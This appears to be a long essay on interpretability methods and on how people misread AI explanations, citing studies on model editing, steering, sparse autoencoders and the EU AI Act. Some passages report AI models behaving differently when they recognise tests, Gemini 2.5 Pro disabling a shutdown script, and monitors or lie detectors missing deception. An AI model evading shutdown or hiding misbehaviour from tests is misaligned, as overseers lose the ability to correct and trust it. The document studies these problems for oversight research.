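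Editing should then have worked worse for those facts, but it didn't. At layer 6, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was slightly negative, at −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. These figures partly reflect how well ROME works, since its average score was above 96% in every layer but the last, which left little variation for the location of a fact to explain. However, the result also held for other editing methods and for other tasks, such as erasing a fact, and the tracing effect never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation.

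Hase and colleagues suggest that information builds up over many layers, so an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. A successful edit therefore doesn't reveal where the fact is stored. Causal tracing may correctly identify where the model carries a fact without showing where an engineer can best change it.

Researchers often edit the part of a model they have identified and treat a successful edit as proof that they found the right part. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, show that a successful edit can be weak evidence. They repeated an experiment in which probes had picked out the 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads that best distinguished true answers from false ones. Pushing the activations of those heads in the "true" direction made the model more truthful, while doing the same to 16 random heads usually had no noticeable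 effect. This looks like good evidence that truthfulness resides in the selected heads.

But the probe data had determined both the choice of heads and the direction of the push, so heads with poor probes also got poor edits. Wang and Veitch instead trained the best possible edit for each set of heads. These edits worked about as well at the selected heads as retraining the model's attention layers for truthfulness, and often just as well at random heads. When they tried 24 random heads one at a time, 5 were each enough on their own, although none of the 5 had an accurate probe. In Geneformer, the heads that best matched known gene regulation were no more important than random ones for predicting the effects of silencing a gene.

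An engineer who only wants a more truthful model may not mind which head the edit uses, but the choice matters a great deal for monitoring. Someone who watched the 16 selected heads for signs of dishonesty could miss a change elsewhere that made the model lie.

### Features that detect and features that steer

Steering means adding an internal feature to a model's activations while it writes, to push the text towards a concept. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of finding such features for 500 concepts in two small open models from Google's Gemma 2 family. It measured how well each method detected a concept in a text and how well it steered. For steering, a language model gave each text three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so it is zero if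 any of them is zero.

| Method | Detecting the concept (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of retraining | – | 0.615 |
| Direction trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by its AUROC | 0.917 | 0.157 |
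| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The linear probe is among the best methods for detection and the worst for steering. The two rows for sparse autoencoders show the difference between detection and steering even more clearly, because choosing features that detect the concept much better made steering slightly worse.

Suppressor variables may explain part of the probe's failure. Suppose the two electrodes from the earlier example, x₁ = s + n and x₂ = n, are instead two activations, where s is the concept and n is something unrelated. The best probe has weights of 1 and −1. Adding these weights to the activations raises x₁ by 1 and lowers x₂ by 1, which is the same as raising s by 2 and lowering n by 1, so the model gets an unwanted change along with the intended one. The difference between the average activations for texts with and without the concept has no such component, because n is the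 same on average in both groups. Steering with this difference worked more than twice as well as steering with the probe. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, raise the same concern about sparse autoencoders, which have one set of weights for detecting a feature and another for rebuilding the activations from it. They recommend using the second set to represent the feature.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) offer a different explanation in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*. They separate input features, which respond to certain words in the text, from output features, which make the model write certain words. To score a feature, they first list the words it would promote if it fed directly into the model's output. The feature gets a high input score if those same words activate it. For the output score, they amplify the feature while the model reads the neutral phrase "In my experience,"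 and check whether the listed words become more likely.

Few features had both a high input score and a high output score. One feature in layer 8 responded to the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was almost zero. Amplifying it moderately did nothing useful, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it produced coherent sentences about hair. Features with high input scores were most common in the early layers, and those with high output scores were most common in the late layers.

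When Arad and colleagues kept only features with an output score of at least 0.1, the steering score on AxBench rose from 0.293 to 0.546 in one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 in another. These are improvements by factors of 1.9 and 1.2 over their own unfiltered features. The two- to threefold improvement they describe is relative to the scores Wu and colleagues had reported. The output score is itself measured with a small intervention, so it's not surprising that it predicts the results of a larger one better than activation patterns do.

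Jørgensen and Hansen complicate this account, because they found that features chosen purely for detecting a topic could steer a model towards it. They matched features to the tags that people put on their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. For example, they labelled a feature "baseball" if it was active in posts with that tag and rarely in others. Steering with these features worked nearly as well as LoRA on AxBench, but not as well as prompting. They also filtered the features by output score, but leaving out that filter made only a modest difference.

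So the same feature can work for both detection and steering, but the selection here was favourable. Jørgensen and Hansen kept at most the 50 best matches between features and tags on each site, and only for tags with at least 50 posts. Wu and colleagues instead sampled concepts from a list of automatically written labels, many of which may have been poor descriptions. An engineer who needs to control one particular behaviour can't choose a concept just because it has a good feature.

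A feature can also be essential to a task but useless for steering. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) studied a task in which the prompt assigns arbitrary labels to combinations of words. For example, a text containing "produce" and "smell" might get the label "find". They found nine features that were active in nearly all of these prompts. Removing them reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine other features with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average.

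They then removed single features in many prompts and recorded how the scores of all possible next words changed. These changes rarely pointed in the same direction every time, as they would if a feature always promoted the same words. Removing a feature always subtracts the same direction from the activations in its own layer, but the effect on later layers depends on the rest of the prompt. A feature that helps the model copy a label promotes "find" in one prompt and a different word in the next, so amplifying it can't push the text towards any particular concept. Features involved in recalling which country a city is in had more consistent effects, but even those usually spread over several directions.

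### Matching claims to evidence

Joshi and colleagues want interpretability researchers to state which question an experiment answers, using the three layers of seeing, doing and imagining. Their running example is refusal.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Activations in a layer predict refusals | A probe can read refusal from this layer | This layer produces refusals |
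| Changing the activations changes how often the model refuses | Intervening here affects refusal under the tested conditions | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or the effect holds for new attacks |
| For one harmful prompt that the model answered, a certain change would have led to a refusal | The change would have worked in this run | The change would work for other prompts |

The last row is easier for a network than for a patient, because an engineer can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed. It gets harder when the claim is about a concept such as honesty, because someone has to decide which activations represent honesty and what should stay fixed when it changes.

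Even the right kind of experiment may produce results that fit several explanations. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one magnetised, which look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. If mood and topic always change together across the texts in a dataset, no method can separate the two using that dataset alone. Sparse autoencoders have a related problem, because different sets of features can reconstruct the activations about equally well. A good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that the features are the ones the network uses. Convincing labels don't show this either, because automatic descriptions can score highly even on random structure.

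Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers to see how often researchers go beyond their evidence. The wording of roughly half the claims could suggest more than the method had established. Some papers, for example, described a successful patch as the discovery of "the" circuit for a behaviour. That proportion depends on how readers understand verbs such as "encodes", and Joshi and colleagues attribute the mismatch to unsettled terminology and don't regard the findings as unreliable. But they also cite failures of the kind they would expect from their argument, in which edited facts reverted when someone rephrased the question, and probes and steering directions became unreliable on unfamiliar inputs.

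### The pragmatic view

Google DeepMind's interpretability team set a different standard in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published a few months before Joshi and colleagues' paper. The team has given up on reverse-engineering whole networks and now judges its methods by whether they help with measurable tasks, which it calls proxy tasks.

The team's experience with sparse autoencoders was one reason. It had spent much of 2024 getting the autoencoders to rebuild activations more accurately with few features, without learning whether this made them more useful. It learned more by testing them on tasks. The team had expected probes built on the autoencoders' features to hold up better on new kinds of input, but they mostly didn't. The autoencoders did prove useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, such as a goal that other researchers had hidden in a model.

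The post's main example of success concerns Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's language model. Its rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests had fallen to 0%, but it had also become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted an internal feature associated with that recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. They could learn that the 0% was misleading without a complete account of how the model recognises tests. But the 8% reflects how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test only if the subtraction didn't cause misbehaviour in some other way.

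Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would also succeed on that task but fail at the real goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* acknowledges this danger, giving the example of a lie detector that catches a model only when the model writes something like "I should lie now". The detector would do very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss strategic deception. The post recommends continually asking how the task could differ from the goal and testing on different data.

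The two sides disagree less in practice than their slogans suggest. Both would want to test an edit on inputs that played no part in finding it. If those inputs cover the situations in which people will use the model, the measured effect is what the engineer needs, and the name of the internal feature hardly matters. The causal argument is stronger where such tests are impossible, for instance when engineers worry about a future model that behaves well whenever it detects a test. Confidence in an edit must then come from some reason to expect the same mechanism to operate in the untested cases. Joshi and colleagues concede that the strongest guarantees are exceptionally hard to obtain.

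Sometimes the best experiment is to change the prompt rather than the inside of the model. The DeepMind team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down while it was working through a list of maths problems. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused because it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. The team tested this by stating in the prompt that the shutdown took absolute precedence, and the model then complied every time.

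## How overseers read AI explanations and what they need before acting

The DeepMind team could test its explanation of Gemini's behaviour by changing the prompt and running the model again. Most people who receive explanations from AI systems, such as doctors, loan officers and job counsellors, can't run such a test before deciding what to do. Even if an explanation describes the model accurately, they may take it for a description of the world and try to change the wrong thing.

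### Advice to a friend

Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems’ predictions skew lay users’ causal intuitions*, ran two experiments with 364 people in all. In the first, 93 participants advised a friend called Tom, who wanted a higher salary, by considering nine factors one at a time. These included an advanced degree, which might well raise his pay; renting a penthouse, which is more likely to be a result of high pay; and owning an office plant, which probably has nothing to do with pay.

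Participants were randomly assigned to three groups. One group heard nothing about AI. Another learned that an AI system used these factors and had predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000. The last group also got a counterfactual explanation for each factor, for example that the system would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had owned an office plant. Everyone then rated each factor from 0 to 100 on whether they would expect people with it to earn more and whether they would recommend it to Tom as a way to raise his salary.

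| Groups compared | Do people with this factor earn more? | Would you recommend it to Tom? |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction against no AI | Higher ratings (p = 0.03) | No clear difference (p = 0.74) |
| Explanation against prediction alone | No clear difference (p = 0.36) | Higher ratings (p < 0.001) |

People rated the factors as better predictors after learning that an AI system used them, which is reasonable. The explanations didn't raise those ratings significantly further, but they made people more willing to tell Tom to act. Ratings for the degree and the choice between public and private employers hardly changed, probably because they were high to begin with. The increase came from the other seven factors, most of which make poor advice.

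The effect was fairly small, and people risked nothing by advising an imaginary friend. They also learned from the explanations that each factor alone would have changed the prediction. They might reasonably have treated a strong correlation as weak evidence of a cause, but then their ratings of the factors as predictors should have gone up too.

In the second experiment, with 271 people, half saw a note explaining that AI systems learn correlations and that the factors don't necessarily cause higher pay. Participants who got explanations also read that the explanations described only correlations. The note lowered this group's willingness to recommend action (p = 0.01) to about the level of those who had seen only the prediction.

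The note was only a partial remedy. In this experiment, people who saw only the prediction were more willing to recommend action than people who heard nothing about AI (p = 0.02), and adding the note had no significant effect on them. Tešić and Hahn also repeated the note before asking about the factors, which is more than most software does.

### A plausible mechanism

Readers can make the same mistake without any AI. Myint et al. (2018), in *Explanation of observational data engenders a causal belief about smoking and cancer*, put a quiz question into a large online course on data analysis. The students had just learned the difference between an inferential study, which shows that two things go together in a population, and a causal one. The question described a random sample in which smoking and lung cancer went together. A randomly chosen half of the students also read that the study's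 researchers thought the reason was carcinogens in smoke, such as arsenic and benzene.

The extra sentence contained no new data, so the right answer was still "inferential". Among 5,088 students whose four options included "inferential" and "causal", 31.8% of those who saw the sentence chose "causal", compared with 16.6% of those who didn't. When the course ran again later that year, the figures were 34.2% and 14.3%.

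Smoking does cause lung cancer, and Myint et al. expect that a less familiar example would have produced a smaller effect. A known mechanism is also legitimate evidence for a cause, but the students mistakenly credited the study with evidence that came from elsewhere. People who read a feature attribution can easily make the same mistake, because they can often think of a mechanism themselves. The doctor in the sepsis example fit low blood pressure into a story about the infection without prompting.

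### Job counsellors

In *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It*, Wan, Belo and colleagues (2024) studied counsellors handling real cases at a public employment service in the European Union. The counsellors judge whether each newly registered person is likely to be out of work for a year or more. From October 2019 to June 2020, a model rated each person's risk as low, medium or high, and the counsellors could keep or change the rating. In three job centres, 79 counsellors also saw the six features that SHAP ranked highest, while 77 counsellors in three other centres saw only the rating. The researchers later checked who had remained unemployed.

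The model tended to rate college graduates as higher risk, while the counsellors tended to lower their ratings. The researchers examined 5,728 cases that the model had rated as high risk. Where the explanation didn't include college education, the final assessments were 3.5 percentage points less accurate in centres with explanations than in centres without them. Where it did include college education, the gap was 10.4 points wider. Most of this increase came from cases in which counsellors had changed the model's assessment.

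Wan and colleagues think that the explanations drew counsellors' attention to the point of disagreement and away from everything else about the person. They didn't measure what the counsellors believed about causes, so it is also possible that counsellors read the explanations as causal claims. A degree may help people find work even if graduates who turn up at a job centre stay unemployed longer than other jobseekers with similar records. A counsellor who read "college education" as a claim that degrees make people unemployable would be right to reject that claim, but might reject a correct prediction along with it. If so, reading an attribution causally can also lead people to ignore a model when they should rely on it.

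Six centres are very few for a randomised experiment. However, a general difference in skill between the centres can't explain the 10.4 points, because that figure compares cases with and without college education in both groups of centres. The researchers also note that disagreement could improve decisions in other settings, if the counsellors have information that the model lacks.

An explanation can also mislead when it agrees with what the overseer already believes. *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (Wan, Belo and Zejnilović, 2022), an earlier analysis of the same experiment, found that counsellors became more confident when the explanation listed features they already considered strong causes. The model had 95 features and could rely on any of them for the reasons given in the earlier sections, so a match between the list and a counsellor's beliefs is only weak support for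 those beliefs.

### Easy explanations and persuasive ones

People can also misread what an explanation shows about the model. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues showed 200 people four kinds of explanation of models that predicted disease risk, then asked them to judge statements as true, false or impossible to infer. A bar chart of feature importance, for example, shows how much body mass index matters to the model, but not whether a higher value raises or lowers the predicted risk.

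The two kinds of explanation that people understood best, importance charts and plots of the model's decisions, also led to unsupported conclusions most often. People who drew such conclusions were more confident than those who recognised that the explanation didn't contain the answer. So a provider can't assume that a clearer chart will prevent misreadings, and an overseer's confidence is a poor sign that they have understood the chart.

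A language model's explanation is usually fluent text. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high school graduates eight hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, each with an answer from DeepSeek R1. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants earned a bonus for judging correctly whether an answer was right, and about 25 people saw each kind of explanation.

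| Shown with the problem | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Explanation rated as helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | – |
| Answer and an argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 72.4% |
| Answer and the model's full reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% | 56.5% |
| Answer and a summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 64.0% |

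Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided arguments and reasoning texts persuade people whether or not the answer is right, but their figures support a weaker claim. The reasoning text made people accept many more right answers and about as many wrong ones as before. The one-sided argument added only about four mistakes, with roughly 100 judgements of wrong answers in each condition. Showing people both sides looks most promising, but the seven-point reduction is about one standard error, so it could easily be chance.

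The last column is more worrying for anyone who uses explanations to understand a model. It shows how often participants thought an explanation helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They rated the one-sided arguments highest, but a different model wrote those after the answer already existed, so they weren't a record of how DeepSeek R1 solved the problem.

The experiment tested whether people could spot wrong answers, not whether they confused correlations with causes. But a reader faces both problems when a language model recommends an action and argues for it. Asking for the case against the recommendation may help the reader spot a wrong answer, and it might also bring up a confounder the reader hadn't considered.

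### Microscope AI

Some AI safety researchers have proposed relying much more heavily on human readers. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019) describes a proposal that Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI, calls microscope AI. The idea is to train a model only to predict, use interpretability tools to study what it has learned, and let people decide how to act on the findings. Olah presents this as an alternative to agents, the form many researchers expect the most capable AI systems to take. Hubinger stresses that the post is his own interpretation of Olah's views.

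Using a network as a microscope means studying what it has learned rather than having it answer questions. People normally use Google Translate for its translations. If they used it as a microscope, they would study the knowledge of languages that the network must contain in order to translate, and might never use the translations.

The safety argument is that a model can't pursue a harmful goal through actions if it takes none. People also don't have to trust its answers, because they work with knowledge they have examined. Olah agrees that microscopes are unlikely to compete with agents, and he puts more hope in other uses of interpretability. But if interpretability tools became very good and the leading developers had a long lead, they might manage with microscopes for some time, perhaps long enough to learn how to build safe agents.

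Hubinger discusses inspecting models for faults on the condition that the model isn't actively trying to deceive the tools. A microscope would seem to need the same condition. Its safety case also covers only harm that the model does. The drug companies gave torcetrapib to thousands of patients without an AI agent's involvement, because they believed that raising HDL cholesterol protects the heart.

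### From the model to the world

Anyone who wants to intervene in the world based on structure they find inside a predictive model must infer both that the model uses this structure and that the structure reflects causal relationships in the world.

Ablation and patching can support inferences about how a model makes its predictions. Goodfire got about this far with its Alzheimer's classifier, which relied on the length of DNA fragments for reasons nobody has yet established. Inferences about the world are harder, and better tools for looking inside networks don't necessarily help.

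The pump from the earlier example shows why. Let G₁ be the graph in which vibration causes overheating and G₂ the one in which overheating causes vibration. Both give every possible record the same probability. Someone trains a network on the records and finds R inside it. R depends only on the records and on how the training went, so it is equally likely under both graphs. Bayes' rule then gives

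P(G₁ | R) / P(G₂ | R) = [P(R | G₁) / P(R | G₂)] × [P(G₁) / P(G₂)] = P(G₁) / P(G₂).

An engineer who thought the two graphs equally likely before looking inside the network should still think so afterwards, even with a perfect microscope.

An experiment can settle the question quickly. If the engineer cools the pump, it should vibrate in 40% of hours under G₁ and in 20% under G₂. Suppose it vibrates in 22 of the next 100 hours. The probability of this result under G₂ divided by its probability under G₁ is

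(0.2/0.4)²² × (0.8/0.6)⁷⁸ ≈ 1,300.

The engineer should now be nearly certain that overheating causes vibration, as long as the fan affects the pump only by cooling it and one hour's result doesn't influence the next.

The calculation with R assumes that the network learned only from passive records that fit both graphs. A language model trained on reports of experiments on pumps may well contain knowledge that distinguishes G₁ from G₂. A reader still has to find out where that knowledge came from. A language model trained on medical articles from before the torcetrapib trial would probably have learned that raising HDL cholesterol prevents heart attacks, because many researchers expected that it would.

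Evidence from outside the model can come from a new experiment, an old trial, a natural experiment such as the inheritance of a gene variant, or knowledge of how the records came about, as with the stained fingers.

### What defenders can reply

A defender of interpretability can point out that most of its proposed uses don't require inferring facts about the world from a model. Olah's favourite use is auditing, in which researchers look for faults in a model before anyone uses it. An auditor who finds that an X-ray model relies on text markers can reject it without learning anything about lungs.

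Microscopes can also help people choose what to test. Suppose 10 of 1,000 genes influence a disease, and a laboratory can knock out only 50. If it picks them at random, it will find half a gene on average. If a model's top 50 includes 3 of the 10, the laboratory will find six times as many. The other 47 may be consequences of the disease, but including them does little harm because the knockouts will show that they don't influence it. The laboratory can use the model's suggestions without evidence that they are causes, as long as they save enough experiments to be worth the trouble.

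This reply requires little of the model, but someone still has to show that its suggestions are better than those from a simpler method. The heart-tissue experiments with Geneformer didn't include that comparison, and in the gene-silencing tests a simpler ranking did better.

Another possible reply is that the check sometimes takes very little effort, as it does for AlphaZero's chess ideas. Software engineers can often test a suggested fix on a copy of the program. Microscope AI looks most promising in such fields and least promising where a test takes years and can harm people, as with heart drugs.

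Testing weakens the safety case slightly, because every experiment is an action in the world. But people choose the experiment, and they can start small and stop it. If they let an AI system choose and run the experiments to save time, they are using an agent again.

### What European law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. Under Article 14, which the European Commission's *Article 14* page reproduces with the amendments of 2026, a provider must supply such a system in a way that enables the people overseeing it to do several things, "as appropriate and proportionate". They must be able to

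- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions,
- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, known as automation bias,
- interpret the output correctly, taking into account the available interpretation tools,
- disregard or reverse the output, and
- stop the system safely.

The European Commission's *Article 13* also requires the instructions for use to include, where applicable, information that helps the organisation using the system to interpret its output and use it appropriately.

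Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists in an annex, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products, according to the amendments on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of legislation. Systems on the market before these dates generally fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The rules were delayed partly because the technical standards weren't ready. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, notes that the standards bodies had published one by then, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

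Article 14 doesn't define a correct interpretation. A counsellor who reads a SHAP chart as a description of the model interprets it correctly, but the article doesn't expressly require the provider to say that changing a feature may not change the outcome. The clause on automation bias doesn't cover this either, because Tom's adviser might be right to believe the prediction about his salary and still be wrong to recommend an office plant.

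There is still a good argument that the Article covers causal misreadings. Oversight has to reduce the risks from "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as well as from intended use. After experiments like Tešić and Hahn's, a provider can foresee that some people will treat explanations as advice. Overseers must also understand the limits of a system that has learned only correlations. Courts and regulators have not yet decided whether this reading is right.

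A provider could address the concern without much technical work by stating what kind of evidence supports each feature. Next to "has not taken a training course", the screen might show: "People who take courses find work sooner. No trial has tested whether the courses are the reason." This is more specific than a general warning about correlations, though nobody in these experiments tested whether it works better.

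### Evidence for each use

The evidence an overseer needs depends on what they want to do with the explanation.

| Use | What the overseer needs to know | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | How likely the outcome is if people carry on as before | Accurate, calibrated predictions for recent cases in the same setting, under the same treatment or policy |
| Debugging | What the model's output depends on | Tests that change the suspected input or internal feature, compare this with similar changes elsewhere, and repeat it on new cases |
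| Choosing a hypothesis | Which possible cause to test first | A record of the model's suggestions succeeding more often than those from a simpler method |
| Changing the world | What the action would do to the outcome | A randomised trial of the action, or other data together with a causal graph that people can defend on outside evidence |

Forecasting doesn't require an explanation, but one may reveal that the model relies on a shortcut that will fail later. When an action is cheap, harmless and easy to reverse, an overseer can reasonably try it on weaker evidence and measure what happens. The requirements in the last row matter most for actions that are expensive or dangerous, or that prevent anyone from learning what would have happened otherwise.

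Suppose an AI assistant at an employment service recommends a training course for Ana, who has just lost her job in a shop. The assistant uses a predictive model that estimates her risk of still being unemployed in a year at 60%. If her record showed a completed course, the estimate would be 50%.

If the service only wants to estimate next year's spending on benefits, it can use the 60% without knowing why Ana's risk is high. But it should check that about 60% of recent registrants with such a score stayed unemployed, and that neither the job market nor the service's own programmes have changed much since.

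A counsellor who doubts the explanation can enter a course in a copy of Ana's record and run the model again. If the output falls to 50%, the explanation is right about the model. But the counsellor may know that people who care for small children seldom sign up for courses and take longer to find work. If the records don't include childcare, some or all of the ten points could be due to childcare rather than the lack of a course.

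The service might then consider a trial, but it can afford only one this year. The model also relies heavily on age, which nobody can change, and on whether a person's last employer received a wage subsidy. If the model's earlier suggestions have done no better in trials than the counsellors' own, its ranking is no reason to test courses before subsidies. The service might still choose courses because they are oversubscribed, so a lottery would be an easy and fair way to allocate places.

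Suppose 2,000 people apply for 1,000 course places, which are assigned by lottery. A year later, 60% of those who lost the lottery are unemployed, compared with 55% of those who won. The courses therefore reduce unemployment by about five percentage points, half the reduction the model's output suggested. At that rate, the service has to offer 20 places for each additional person in work, rather than 10. The 95% interval for the effect runs from 0.7 to 9.3 points, so the true number of places could be from 11 to about 140. Whether the courses are worth the money depends on what each one costs.

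If the service couldn't hold a lottery, it could try double machine learning on its records, but it would first have to record childcare and any other important reason why some people take courses and others don't.

The trial measured an average effect among people who had applied for a course, and Ana hadn't applied, so it doesn't settle what she should do. If she is interested and has the time, recommending the course is reasonable, and her counsellor should tell her about the five points from the trial instead of the ten from the model. If the service later expands the courses, it should keep allocating some places by lottery. Otherwise its next model will again learn only from people who chose the course themselves or were chosen by counsellors.
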